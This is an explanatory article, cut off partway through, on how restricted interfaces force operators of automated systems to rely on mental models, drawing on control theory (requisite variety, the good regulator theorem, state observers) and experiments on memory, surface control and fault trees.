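# How restricted interfaces make operators depend on mental models of automated systems

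## What is a mental model, and what makes an interface restrictive?

An operator is a person who controls or supervises an automated system and is responsible for what it does. Examples include pilots, power station staff, and people who give AI software long tasks. Few operators can see the process itself, so they rely on an interface, the displays and controls they use to monitor the system and act on it. They work out the rest from a mental model, which is their internal picture of how the system works and what state it is in. If that picture is wrong, they can confidently do the wrong thing. Control engineers have used the idea of a mental model since the 1960s, and psychologists took it up later.

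### Supervisory control

This kind of work is usually called supervisory control. Automation acts on the process, while a person watches and adjusts the automation. With a home thermostat, for example, a person sets a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. Engineers call this cycle of measuring and correcting a control loop, and say the thermostat "closes" it.

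*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict definition, the operator sets a computer's starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators. The broad definition also includes a computer that only combines data into a display, or that turns a general command into detailed actions without checking the results as it goes. The operator may not know which arrangement is in use, because everything the operator sees or does passes through the computer in both.

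Supervising an automated system can involve as little as a lift attendant noticing a late passenger and pressing "door open". Operators in a nuclear plant do much more. Electronics trigger the emergency systems when something goes badly wrong, but the operators must take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy described a cycle common to all such jobs, in which the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the result. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds diagnosing problems, which is when operators depend most on their understanding of the machine.

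Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described supervisory control as a chain. The operator deals with one computer, which deals with one or more others closer to the task, and those act on the process. A gap, such as a time delay or a limit on how much data can pass, typically separates the two kinds of computer. Sheridan also distinguished the true state of the process from measurements of it. The state is the set of values that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. The operator receives measurements through the chain rather than the state itself, and there may be fewer measurements than state values.

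### What a mental model is

The term "mental model" is widely used, but Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found few explicit definitions of it. They based their own on the purposes that different fields had given the idea. They defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do. They worried about the breadth of this definition, because if the term covers everything an operator knows, research on mental models risks concluding only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

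*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Research Council report on software users, defines a mental model more narrowly, as knowledge of a system's components, how they are related and how the internal processes affect them. This definition leaves out the system's purpose and appearance. The test of such a model is whether its owner can "run" it, imagining an action to predict what would follow. The report contrasts this with rote use. Many users of the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system of the time, printed files by typing two memorised lines that were close to gibberish, changing only the file name. This works until the printer behaves unexpectedly. Sheridan similarly argued that an operator who does not understand a process can learn what a control does only by using it on the real process.

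Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people do. Rouse and Morris described an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, who trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor an automatic controller, then gave both groups a monitoring task. The people with manual training did clearly better, although they no longer had the feel of the control stick. Kessel and Wickens concluded that the two groups had formed different models. That inference seems fair, but it doesn't establish what either model contained.

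A mental model contains lasting knowledge of how the system works and a running estimate of its present state, and either can be wrong while the other is right. A driver with a broken fuel gauge knows roughly how far the car goes on a litre and keeps a rough count of the litres left. If somebody else uses the car without telling the driver, the driver can run out of fuel despite being right about consumption. Rouse and Morris called the two kinds of knowledge "function" and "state", and they noted that researchers in manual control saw the mental model as the basis for estimating the state variables that no display shows.

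Many researchers use "situation awareness" to mean the running estimate plus a forecast. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) quotes the definition by the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. The terms are not used consistently, however. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes the perception of current states in the mental model, but elsewhere the National Academies list the mental model, along with the display, as one of several things that produce situation awareness. For the study of interfaces, it is convenient to use "mental model" for both the knowledge and the estimate, since a poor interface can spoil either, though the two may need different remedies. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley says that transparent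 displays support awareness of the present and near future, while explanations, which mostly cover what a system has already done, help build mental models.

### Whose model?

The designers of a system also have a model of it. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, called theirs the Design Model and the operator's the User's Model. The operator encounters only the System Image, which consists of the knobs, dials, displays, manuals and error messages, and forms the User's Model by interpreting it. Designers who want the two models to agree can change only the System Image, and in practice mostly the interface, because people do not always read manuals. Norman thought that users' models are "neither complete nor accurate" but still guide much of what people do. The Design Model may be unreliable too. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a system may have properties its designers did not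 anticipate.

### The two gulfs

Norman described the operator's difficulty as a pair of gulfs. A person's goals and a machine's physical variables are rarely expressed in the same terms. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions that the controls allow. To cross it, the person forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the machine and the person's judgement of whether things are going well. To cross it, the person perceives the display, interprets it and compares the interpretation with the goal. Kirlik, in a 2006 chapter also called *Cognitive Engineering*, reduced the gulfs to two questions: "How do I get it to work? What is it doing?"

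Kirlik connected the gulfs to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's older distinction between what is proximal, or directly available to a person, and what is distal. For a sailor steering for a harbour at night, the tiller and compass reading are proximal, and the harbour is distal. The sailor cares about the compass only as evidence about the harbour. An interface supplies proximal information and actions, but the operator's goal is usually distal. Often the operator can find out whether the goal has been reached only by combining several readings correctly, which takes a mental model of how they fit together.

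### Five ways to restrict an interface

Every interface omits some information, and usually it should. Norman warned that extra information can distract people from choosing what to do, and Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a display to give everything appropriate to a particular decision "but no more". An interface becomes restrictive when it omits information needed for the task. This can happen in five ways, two of which can be seen in a single household appliance.

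The simplest restriction is the *hidden variable*. Norman owned a refrigerator with two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". The labels suggested that each control worked on its own compartment, but the controls affected each other. Norman suspected that the machine had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. The panel didn't show where the thermostat was or how the air was divided.

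The refrigerator also imposed a *delay*. According to its instruction plate, the owner had to wait 24 hours after a change for the temperatures to settle. Norman complained that by then people no longer remember what they did, so it is hard to correct a mistake or learn from it. Because of the delay, and because he didn't know how the mechanism worked, Norman found it almost impossible to work out how to use the controls. He thought a good description of the mechanism would probably have made them workable without any change to the hardware.

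Information can also be present but *scattered*, over several pages or behind a small window. Someone comparing two train journeys on a phone that shows one at a time has to remember the first price and arrival time while looking at the second. Large systems have the same problem because, as Sheridan and Hennessy observed, no supervisor can be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and the layers of such a system tend to obscure one another. This separation into layers is efficient in normal conditions but can make it very hard to establish the system's condition when something abnormal happens.

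A *lossy summary* gives the same reading for different underlying conditions. A car's engine warning lamp may light for a loose fuel cap or a failing sensor, and the driver cannot tell which from the lamp. Supervisors of people routinely accept this loss of detail, since their staff condense results before reporting them. Sheridan and Hennessy agreed that operators who cannot cope with all the detail need some summarising. They suggested offering more than one kind of display, so that an operator can get past the summary to the details of the task.

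The last restriction is on acting rather than seeing. With *indirect action*, the controls change something other than what the operator cares about. Norman's example was a bath with separate hot and cold taps. The bather wants a certain total flow *F* at a certain temperature *T*, but the taps set the hot flow *h* and the cold flow *c*. If the hot water arrives at 60°C and the cold at 10°C, then

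*F* = *h* + *c*, and *T* = (60*h* + 10*c*) / (*h* + *c*).

Six litres a minute from each tap gives twelve litres a minute at 35°C. To reach 40°C without changing the total, the bather must increase the hot flow by 1.2 litres a minute and reduce the cold flow by the same amount. In practice, people adjust the taps until the water feels right, which works because the temperature responds quickly and mistakes do little harm. A single-lever tap removes the problem because one direction of movement controls flow and another controls temperature. Norman called it clearly superior, but noted that its mechanism is less visible, so a first-time user finds it a little harder to understand.

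### Skill, rule and knowledge

How much a restricted interface hinders the operator depends on how the operator is working at the time. The standard description of these ways of working comes from Jens Rasmussen, who had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). His 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguishes three levels of control and illustrates them with a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. At the skill level, action is smooth and automatic. The operator treats the reading as a *signal*, a quantity to track, and brings the needle back when it drifts from its set point. At the rule level, the operator treats the reading as a *sign*, a cue for a stored rule, such as recalibrating the meter if it shows some flow when the valve is closed. The knowledge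 level is for situations that no rule fits, such as when the meter still shows flow through the closed valve after recalibration. The operator then has to treat the reading as a *symbol*, something to reason with, and consults an explicit mental model of the pipework and begins to suspect a leak.

The operator may use the same needle reading differently in each case, and Rasmussen thought the shift from signs to symbols was difficult. He illustrated this with testimony to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An operator, Frederick, had seen a high level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. He took it to mean too much coolant, as the emergency procedure implied, but the reactor was losing coolant. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications", Frederick explained; they were "implied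 measurements", and the implications held only for the accidents that the designers had foreseen.

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) proposed that an interface should never force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. They argued that perception is fast and takes little effort, while analytical reasoning is slow, proceeds one step at a time and is more prone to error. In complex technical systems, the properties that matter to the operator's goals are usually invisible to the unaided eye, so the operator has to reason them out unless the interface shows them. Vicente and Rasmussen's method, ecological interface design, tries to avoid unnecessary reasoning by making the constraints that govern a system visible on the display.

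The proposal rests on three claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true. The first is that a restricted interface makes operators work things out in their heads, unless they settle for surface control, which means managing how the display looks without reasoning about the process behind it. The second is that operators reason worse in their heads than they do with the relevant facts in view. The third is that a better-designed interface can reverse the damage by displaying what operators would otherwise have to work out.

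## Why does a restricted view require a model?

The usual argument for the first claim, that a restricted interface makes operators work things out in their heads, rests on two results from control theory, and Vicente and Rasmussen start from both. The law of requisite variety holds up, and it limits what a controller can achieve with few actions or little information. The good regulator theorem proves less than the claim in its title and does not cover an operator who sees only part of the system, although many people take it to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The state observer, an engineering method for estimating quantities that no instrument shows, gives a better reason to expect a model.

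### Requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game played on a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response by the regulator, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes small. Ashby assumed that one response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator may be able to hold the outcome constant for three disturbances by changing its response each time. For the fourth it has to reuse a response, which produces a new outcome. Nine disturbances therefore lead to at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. If variety *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

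*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

This is a fact about tables, so no experiment or invention could overturn it. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings to produce uniform negatives.

Ashby's assumption often fails because many systems absorb some disturbances without help. He gave a second version of the law that subtracts another term for this buffering. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn reject the popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as many actions as there are disturbances. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison.

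The law matters for interfaces because a response is useful only if the operator can tell when to make it. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Suppose a machine can fail in nine ways, each with its own remedy, and the interface has a single warning lamp. However many buttons the panel has, an operator who goes only by whether the lamp is lit can use at most two of the nine remedies, so there will be at least five different outcomes.

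One of Ashby's exercises puts a general in a similar position. The opposing army has ten divisions, and each can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. The general learns about them from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the variation in the enemy's manoeuvres. Even complete intelligence would not solve the problem, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

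An operator can learn more from a warning lamp by noting when it lit, what happened just before, and whether it went out after a particular action. To combine these observations, the operator needs a model, meaning some idea of how the machine changes between them.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that regulation requires a model, where earlier writers had only suggested that a model might help. They imagined a system that takes on different states with fixed probabilities. For each state the regulator chooses an action, possibly at random, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy,

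*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same thing always happens.

Conant and Ashby prove this by contradiction. They suppose that in one particular state the best possible regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes an action that leads to a different outcome, *b*. By taking one action more often and the other less, it could make the overall probabilities of *a* and *b* more unequal. That would lower the entropy, so it could not have been the best regulator. All the actions that the best regulator uses in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system because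 the rule maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They conclude that model-making is now compulsory, and that the brain, insofar as it succeeds as a regulator, must model its environment.

The title overstates the result. The proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby admitted that others could do equally well without being models, though they would be "unnecessarily complex". Baez and Wentworth pointed out the gap in blog posts in 2016 and 2021. The theorem also defines a model very loosely. A list that pairs each state with an action qualifies, even if every action is the same, and it need not predict or explain anything. It falls well short of a mental model as Rouse and Morris defined one. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success in the ordinary sense, since a heating system that always leaves the house at 5°C has an entropy of zero.

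The original theorem's most serious limitation for restricted interfaces is that its regulator chooses its action according to the true state of the system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of that state. The operator of a restricted interface does not have this knowledge.

Conant and Ashby explained that a regulator that detects only the effects of a disturbance can never be perfect, because an error must occur before it can make a correction. For example, part of a cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. But in an icy wind, nerves in the cow's skin also detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

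### A version for regulators that see only part of the system

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that allows for a partial view. Their regulator has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. Someone also has to specify which conditions are acceptable, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25°C. The regulator is good if there is a set of combined states of regulator and environment in which every state is acceptable, and the pair never leaves that set once inside.

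Each internal state of the regulator can occur with certain environment states in that set. Virgo and colleagues treat the list of those environment states as what the regulator "believes" about its environment. They proved that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. For each environment state that is still possible, the reasoner works out what state and reading should come next, then discards those whose predicted reading differs from the one received. The reasoner may forget details and keep more possibilities than necessary, but must never rule out a state that is still possible.

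Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, even if it senses only part of that environment. The proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. It does not show that the regulator contains anything a psychologist would recognise as a model. They stress that the observer chooses the interpretation and that the resulting model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, regulates a door but has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door will stay within the acceptable range never changes. A detective also regulates in their sense, but has beliefs that change with every clue. For this reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

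How much of a mental model an operator needs depends on the process and the display. An operator needs hardly any model of a process that settles by itself after every disturbance, but needs more of one when the process drifts or when the display omits important quantities.

### Observability and the state observer

A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and has a correct model can work out its state from the readings. For example, if a train's state on a straight track is its position and speed, an operator who sees only its position can find the speed by comparing two readings a second apart. An operator who sees only its speed can't find the position from any series of readings, because trains in different places can produce identical ones. The operator could add up the distance travelled from a known starting point, but would have to learn that starting point from another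 source.

Engineers have an exact test for linear systems, which they describe with two equations:

next state = *A*·state + *B*·input

reading = *C*·state

*A* describes how the system changes by itself, *B* describes the effect of the inputs, and *C* describes what the display shows. If the state has *n* values, the engineer stacks the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*², up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if *n* of these rows are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For the train, with steps of one second, a position display gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. A speed display gives (0, 1) twice, so its rows are not independent. Computer programs can run a related check of whether an interface shows enough for a task.

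Observability means only that the information is there to be extracted. A state observer is a procedure for extracting it:

estimate′ = *A*·estimate + *B*·input + *L*·(reading − *C*·estimate)

Here estimate′ is the estimate one step later. The term *A*·estimate updates the old estimate for how the system would have changed if left alone. *B*·input adds the effect of what the operator or the automation has just done. *C*·estimate is the reading the display should show if the estimate is right. The difference between the actual reading and the expected reading is the residual, and *L* sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate. If *L* is zero, the observer calculates the estimate without correcting it from the display, as a navigator works out a ship's position from its speed and heading. A large *L* makes the estimate follow the display closely, including any random error in the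 readings.

*A*, *B* and *C* together are the observer's model. If the display showed every state value accurately, the operator could read the state and would need a model only to predict what comes next. When some values are missing, the operator can fill them in only by knowing how the state values affect one another and the readings.

### A tank with no gauge

Suppose a tank holds 50 litres of water. Water flows in at 8 litres a minute and out at 6, and the interface shows only the valve settings. To know how much the tank holds, the operator has to add up the difference between the flows. After ten minutes the operator expects

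50 + 10 × (8 − 6) = 70 litres.

The tank also leaks 0.5 litres a minute without the operator's knowledge, so it actually holds 65 litres. The error in the operator's estimate grows for as long as the leak lasts. The valve settings are inputs, and they look the same whether or not the tank leaks. No reading on the display depends on the volume, so the operator has no residual with which to correct the estimate.

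A level gauge would change this even if the operator's model still left out the leak. Suppose an observer corrects half of the difference between the gauge and its estimate each minute (*L* = 0.5). After ten minutes the estimate is about 66 litres, and from then on it stays about one litre too high instead of drifting further away. The gauge also keeps reading about a litre lower than expected. Random errors would fall on both sides, so a persistent difference in one direction suggests that the model is missing something.

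Now suppose that someone mends the leak, refills the tank to 50 litres, closes both valves and replaces the gauge with a thermometer. A heater adds 419 kilojoules a minute. Warming one litre of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so if no heat escapes, *V* litres warm by

419 / (4.19 × *V*) = 100/*V* degrees a minute.

A rise of 2 degrees in a minute therefore implies a volume of 50 litres, which the operator has inferred from temperature readings. This works only while the heater is on. When it is off, the temperature stays constant whatever the volume, so the volume is no longer observable.

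The calculation also depends on the heater working as the operator assumes. If it is running at half power without the operator knowing, the water warms by 1 degree in a minute, and the same reasoning gives 100 litres. Any rate of warming corresponds to some volume, so the answer doesn't look wrong. An operator who remembers that the tank held 50 litres would expect 2 degrees and notice the discrepancy, but still couldn't tell from the temperature alone whether the tank had gained water or the heater had lost power.

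### An estimator inside the operator

Whether people do anything like this is a separate question. In 1970 Kleinman, Baron and Levison, of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, published the optimal control model, a mathematical description of a person controlling a vehicle, built around a state observer. They assumed that a well-trained and motivated person performs as well as the limits of human perception and movement allow.

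*Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) describes a simulated person who sees the display about 0.2 seconds late and with random errors that grow with the size of the signal. Dividing attention between several displays increases these errors. A Kalman filter, which is an observer with *L* chosen to minimize the expected squared error, uses an internal model of the vehicle to estimate its state 0.2 seconds ago from the readings. A predictor then uses the same model to update the estimate to the present. A control rule converts the estimate into a movement that keeps the error small without being too abrupt, and the simulation adds a lag and some unsteadiness to represent the muscles.

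Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, found that in some tasks an early version of the filter could make a perfect estimate without using the display, by adding up its own control inputs. This is the same sum the tank operator does, but without mistakes. They pointed out that people have neither a perfect model of the system nor exact knowledge of the control movements they have just made, so they added random errors to the filter's record of those movements to prevent perfect estimates of this kind.

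They tested the model on tracking tasks, in which a person watches an indicator drift and uses a hand control to bring it back. In different versions the control set the position, velocity or acceleration of the simulated vehicle. Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application*, compared the results, which were averages over three or four people, with the model's predictions:

| What the control set | Mean squared error, measured | Predicted | Mean squared control movement, measured | Predicted |
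|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Velocity | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| Acceleration | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |

The predictions are within about 10% of the measurements, partly because of tuning. Kleinman and Baron used a slightly shorter muscle lag in the velocity task because it matched the data a little better, and a delay of 0.21 seconds in the acceleration task, compared with 0.15 seconds in the others. A study of pilots landing a short-take-off aircraft was a stricter test, because Kleinman and Killingsworth made their predictions before comparing them with the test data. Baron reports very good agreement.

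The model did less well at predicting how people divide their attention. In one experiment, people controlled four systems at once, each with its own display. They looked directly at one display and followed the others with their peripheral vision. The model predicted a total error score of 4.2, and the measured score was 4.1. But for the display people looked at directly, it predicted 0.49, and the measured score was 0.27. Baron's explanation was that shifting effort between the tasks hardly changed the total score, so people had little reason to find the best division.

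The results show that trained people behave much as if they were combining the display with knowledge of how the vehicle responds. They do not show that people have a Kalman filter in their heads, since a different mechanism might produce the same movements. Baron said that the model was not meant to copy the structure of the human operator. The model usually assumes that the operator's knowledge of the vehicle is perfect, which Baron thought worked well for trained operators but could cause problems with beginners. Kleinman suggested that people learn a system by adjusting their internal model until the residuals look random. In support, he noted that better-trained people showed less random error in tracking experiments.

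Tracking is also much faster than most supervisory control. Kleinman observed that people steering supertankers and submarines have long pauses to "think", and he left open whether they behave like people doing quick, continuous tasks. The closest evidence comes from Gai and Curry, who used the estimating part of the model to predict how quickly people would notice a failure while monitoring a simulated automatic landing approach. According to Baron, the predicted and observed times agreed well. Muralidharan and Baron extended the model to operators supervising several remotely piloted vehicles, but at the time of Baron's review nobody had tested that version in an experiment.

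### Where the model can be held

Vicente and Rasmussen concluded from the law of requisite variety that hiding the complexity of a process doesn't remove it, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with it. One of them also has to supply the model of the process. If the tank has no gauge, the operator has to keep the running total in mind. If a display shows inflow, outflow and contents as a balance, the operator can read the total from the screen.

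Alternatively, a computer could hold the model, run the observer and show the operator its estimate of the volume. With only the valve settings as input, however, it would also arrive at 70 litres, and the operator would see a precise figure with no sign that it was wrong. If the computer also had a gauge reading, it could calculate a residual that could reveal the leak, but this would help the operator only if the interface showed the residual or raised an alarm. Otherwise, the operator would need a mental model of the computer as well as of the tank to judge when to trust the estimate.

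## How do operators respond to what the interface leaves out?

Control theory shows what an operator would have to work out to control a partly hidden process well. Evidence on whether operators do this comes from laboratory experiments and visits to working plants. Some operators build an understanding of the process. Others memorise what they would otherwise have to look up, go by the appearance of the display, or make their own aids. One operator may do all of these in a single shift.

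### Memorising

People can look up information that an interface scatters over several windows at any time, but they often don't, even when looking takes about a second. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, asked 72 undergraduates to program a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. Each show's start time, end time, day and channel were listed in a window just below the recorder. One group of 24 students could see these details throughout. For a second group of 24, grey boxes covered the details, and the students had to click on a box to see what it hid. The remaining 24 had to memorise the details and pass a test on them before each attempt. They also had grey boxes, and consulting them hid the recorder.

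Gray and Fu estimated that glancing at a visible detail takes about half a second, while moving the mouse and uncovering one takes 1 to 1.5 seconds. Remembering a detail seen only in passing takes 0.5 to 1 second, and remembering a well-learned one takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. If people use whichever source is quicker, the grey-box group should rely on weak memories and make the most mistakes, and the group that had memorised the details should make the fewest.

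The students repeated each show until they got it right twice in a row, so every failed attempt kept them in the experiment longer. The memorisers needed significantly fewer attempts than either other group. The grey-box group needed more attempts than the group that could see everything, but not significantly more. Gray and Fu also looked for smaller slips within successful attempts, where a student began a setting, left it before it was correct and had to come back to it. These slips made up only about 1% of the recorded steps, but 75% of the grey-box group made at least one, compared with 50% of the group that could see everything and 42% of the memorisers.

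The grey-box group uncovered an average of only 1.3 details in each successful attempt, usually just before entering a setting and hardly ever afterwards to check it. Gray and Fu repeated the fully visible condition with eight students and an eye tracker. These students consulted the details about four times as often, but they also seldom checked a setting just after entering it. All the mistakes were avoidable, because the correct answers were at most a click away.

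Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, later described this experiment as showing that errors rise steadily with access cost, the time and effort needed to look something up. That is stronger than the original result, given that the two groups who had not memorised the details did not differ significantly in failed attempts. Their own experiments varied access cost more finely. Students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks from one window into another, taking the blocks from a third. Only one window could be open at a time. In the third experiment, six groups of up to 18 students had to wait for different lengths of time before the pattern appeared:

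| Delay before the pattern appeared (seconds) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the student opened the pattern, per trial | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Length of the first look (seconds) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Blocks correctly placed after the first look | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

As the delay grew, students looked at the pattern less often, studied it for longer and kept more of it in memory. The other two experiments produced the same shift. One used a one-second delay, and the other shrank the button that uncovered the pattern, which made it slower to hit. A difference of roughly 0.05 seconds between two of the conditions had no significant effect.

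Gray and colleagues explain these results with the soft constraints hypothesis. They propose that in the small steps of a task, which last from about a third of a second to three seconds, people choose the mix of looking, moving and remembering that takes the least time. A second spent remembering counts the same as a second spent moving the mouse. According to the rival minimum memory hypothesis, people avoid using memory even when looking takes longer.

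An earlier block-copying study by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz, in which every window stayed visible, supported the minimum memory hypothesis. People preferred to look at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position, even though this took about 3 seconds and getting both from a single look took only 1.5. Gray and colleagues objected that people used the single look only towards the end of a trial, when they might already have learned much of the pattern. In that case, the 1.5 seconds would leave out most of the time they had spent memorising it.

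To test their hypothesis, Gray and colleagues wrote a program to work out what someone who cared only about time would do. It chose how many blocks to memorise at each look, using realistic times for human movements and a memory that sometimes failed. For each delay, it learned the quickest choices over 100,000 practice trials. With no delay, it was quickest to memorise two blocks at the first look. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, it was quickest to attempt all eight, although attempting five, six or seven would have added less than 0.2 seconds to the whole trial.

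Gray and colleagues let the program make some less than ideal choices and tuned four of its settings to match the number of blocks that students placed after the first look. Its predictions of that number were typically within 0.1 of a block. Without further tuning, it also predicted the number of looks to within about 0.4 and the length of the first look to within about 0.4 seconds.

These results contradict the strictest form of the minimum memory hypothesis, which holds that people always remember as little as possible, but a milder form might still be correct. Gray and colleagues accepted that the experiments alone do not rule out a slight preference for relying less on memory, and they knew of no version of the minimum memory hypothesis precise enough to program and compare with their own hypothesis.

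Saving time on each small step can waste time overall, as it did for the students who had to program the same show again. Gray and Fu expected people controlling an industrial process to rely on memory even more, because they may have to get up and cross the room to read a display. Relying on memory also carries a different risk for operators, because the level in a tank changes after they read it, whereas a television channel stays the same. An operator who remembers a reading from ten minutes ago needs some model of the process to judge what it would be now. Making information harder to reach is not always harmful, however, since in some tasks it encourages people to plan ahead.

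### Building an understanding from symbols

Memorising helps only with facts that the operator can look up and understand. When automation takes people away from the machinery, they may have to learn what the readings mean before they can use them. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes her study of this change in American pulp and paper mills. Workers had stood beside the machines and judged the process by sight, touch, smell and sound. After the mills brought in computer control, they sat in control rooms and followed the process through numbers and symbols on screens.

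Zuboff called the workers' old ability "action-centered" skill. They had acquired it by doing the job and often could not put it into words. Working from screens required what she called "intellective" skill, the ability to infer from figures what is happening in the plant and decide what to do about it. Many workers at first found it hard to believe that the figures stood for anything real, and wanted to see the equipment for themselves.

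This response most resembles a state observer, except that the mill workers had to learn their model on the job, while an engineer gives an observer its model in advance. Zuboff argued that the workers' success depended heavily on managers, who could use the new systems to teach workers about the process or simply to replace their judgement. Her interviews and observations are good evidence of what the change demanded of people, but they can't establish how accurate the workers' new understanding was.

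### Surface control

Operators can also settle for surface control. Vicente and Rasmussen contrast it with deep control, in which a mental model of the process guides the operator. They regard the two as ends of a continuum and argue that people who run industrial processes clearly prefer surface control.

Vicente and Rasmussen's main example is an experiment that Erik Hollnagel reported in 1981, in which control engineers supervised a complex process. According to them, the engineers often treated the process as though it had the same physical structure as the picture on the screen, and tended to disregard how the process worked. This habit leads operators to forget properties that the display doesn't show and to rely on cues that usually, but not always, match the state of the process. They also treat two subsystems as independent if the display shows no link between them, especially if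 the two are far apart. Someone who trusted the control labels on Norman's refrigerator would make this last mistake.

Experiments with diagrams support the same conclusion. A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. Some people received the full tree and others received one with several branches missing. Each person estimated how often the causes on each branch would be responsible.

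People who saw a pruned tree should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to cover the missing causes, but they raised it far too little. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake. When three branches were missing, they raised their estimate only about half as much as they should have. Vicente and Rasmussen note that the error shrank but did not disappear when the experimenters told people to think about causes that the tree omitted. People also judged a set of causes to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

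Later work suggests that expertise gives some protection. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still failed to allow fully for the missing branches.

An incomplete diagram can be worse than none. Vicente and Rasmussen describe Smith's study of management decisions, in which one group received a decision tree with important factors deliberately left out and another group received no diagram. The group with the tree did worse. They assumed it was complete and failed to consider what was missing, whereas the others had to think of the relevant factors for themselves.

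People in the fault-tree and decision-tree studies were judging a fixed diagram and had no process to control. An operator with a process to control might notice a gap in the display when the process responds unexpectedly, but only if the response is visible and arrives soon enough for the operator to connect it with its cause. Hollnagel's engineers were dealing with a process, and they still tended to take the display at face value. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because control engineers should have known enough to look beyond the display.

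### When the display is enough

A practised operator can do very well by relying on appearances, with little deliberate reasoning, if the display shows whatever matters to the choice. Alex Kirlik investigated this in his doctoral research, using a task that Lytton, Jagacinski and Miller (1993) also describe in *Supervisory control in a dynamic and uncertain environment*. Crews of one or two people piloted a simulated scout helicopter and supervised four others. They searched 100 square miles of forest for cargo and enemy craft, and had to divide their attention and resources among several jobs.

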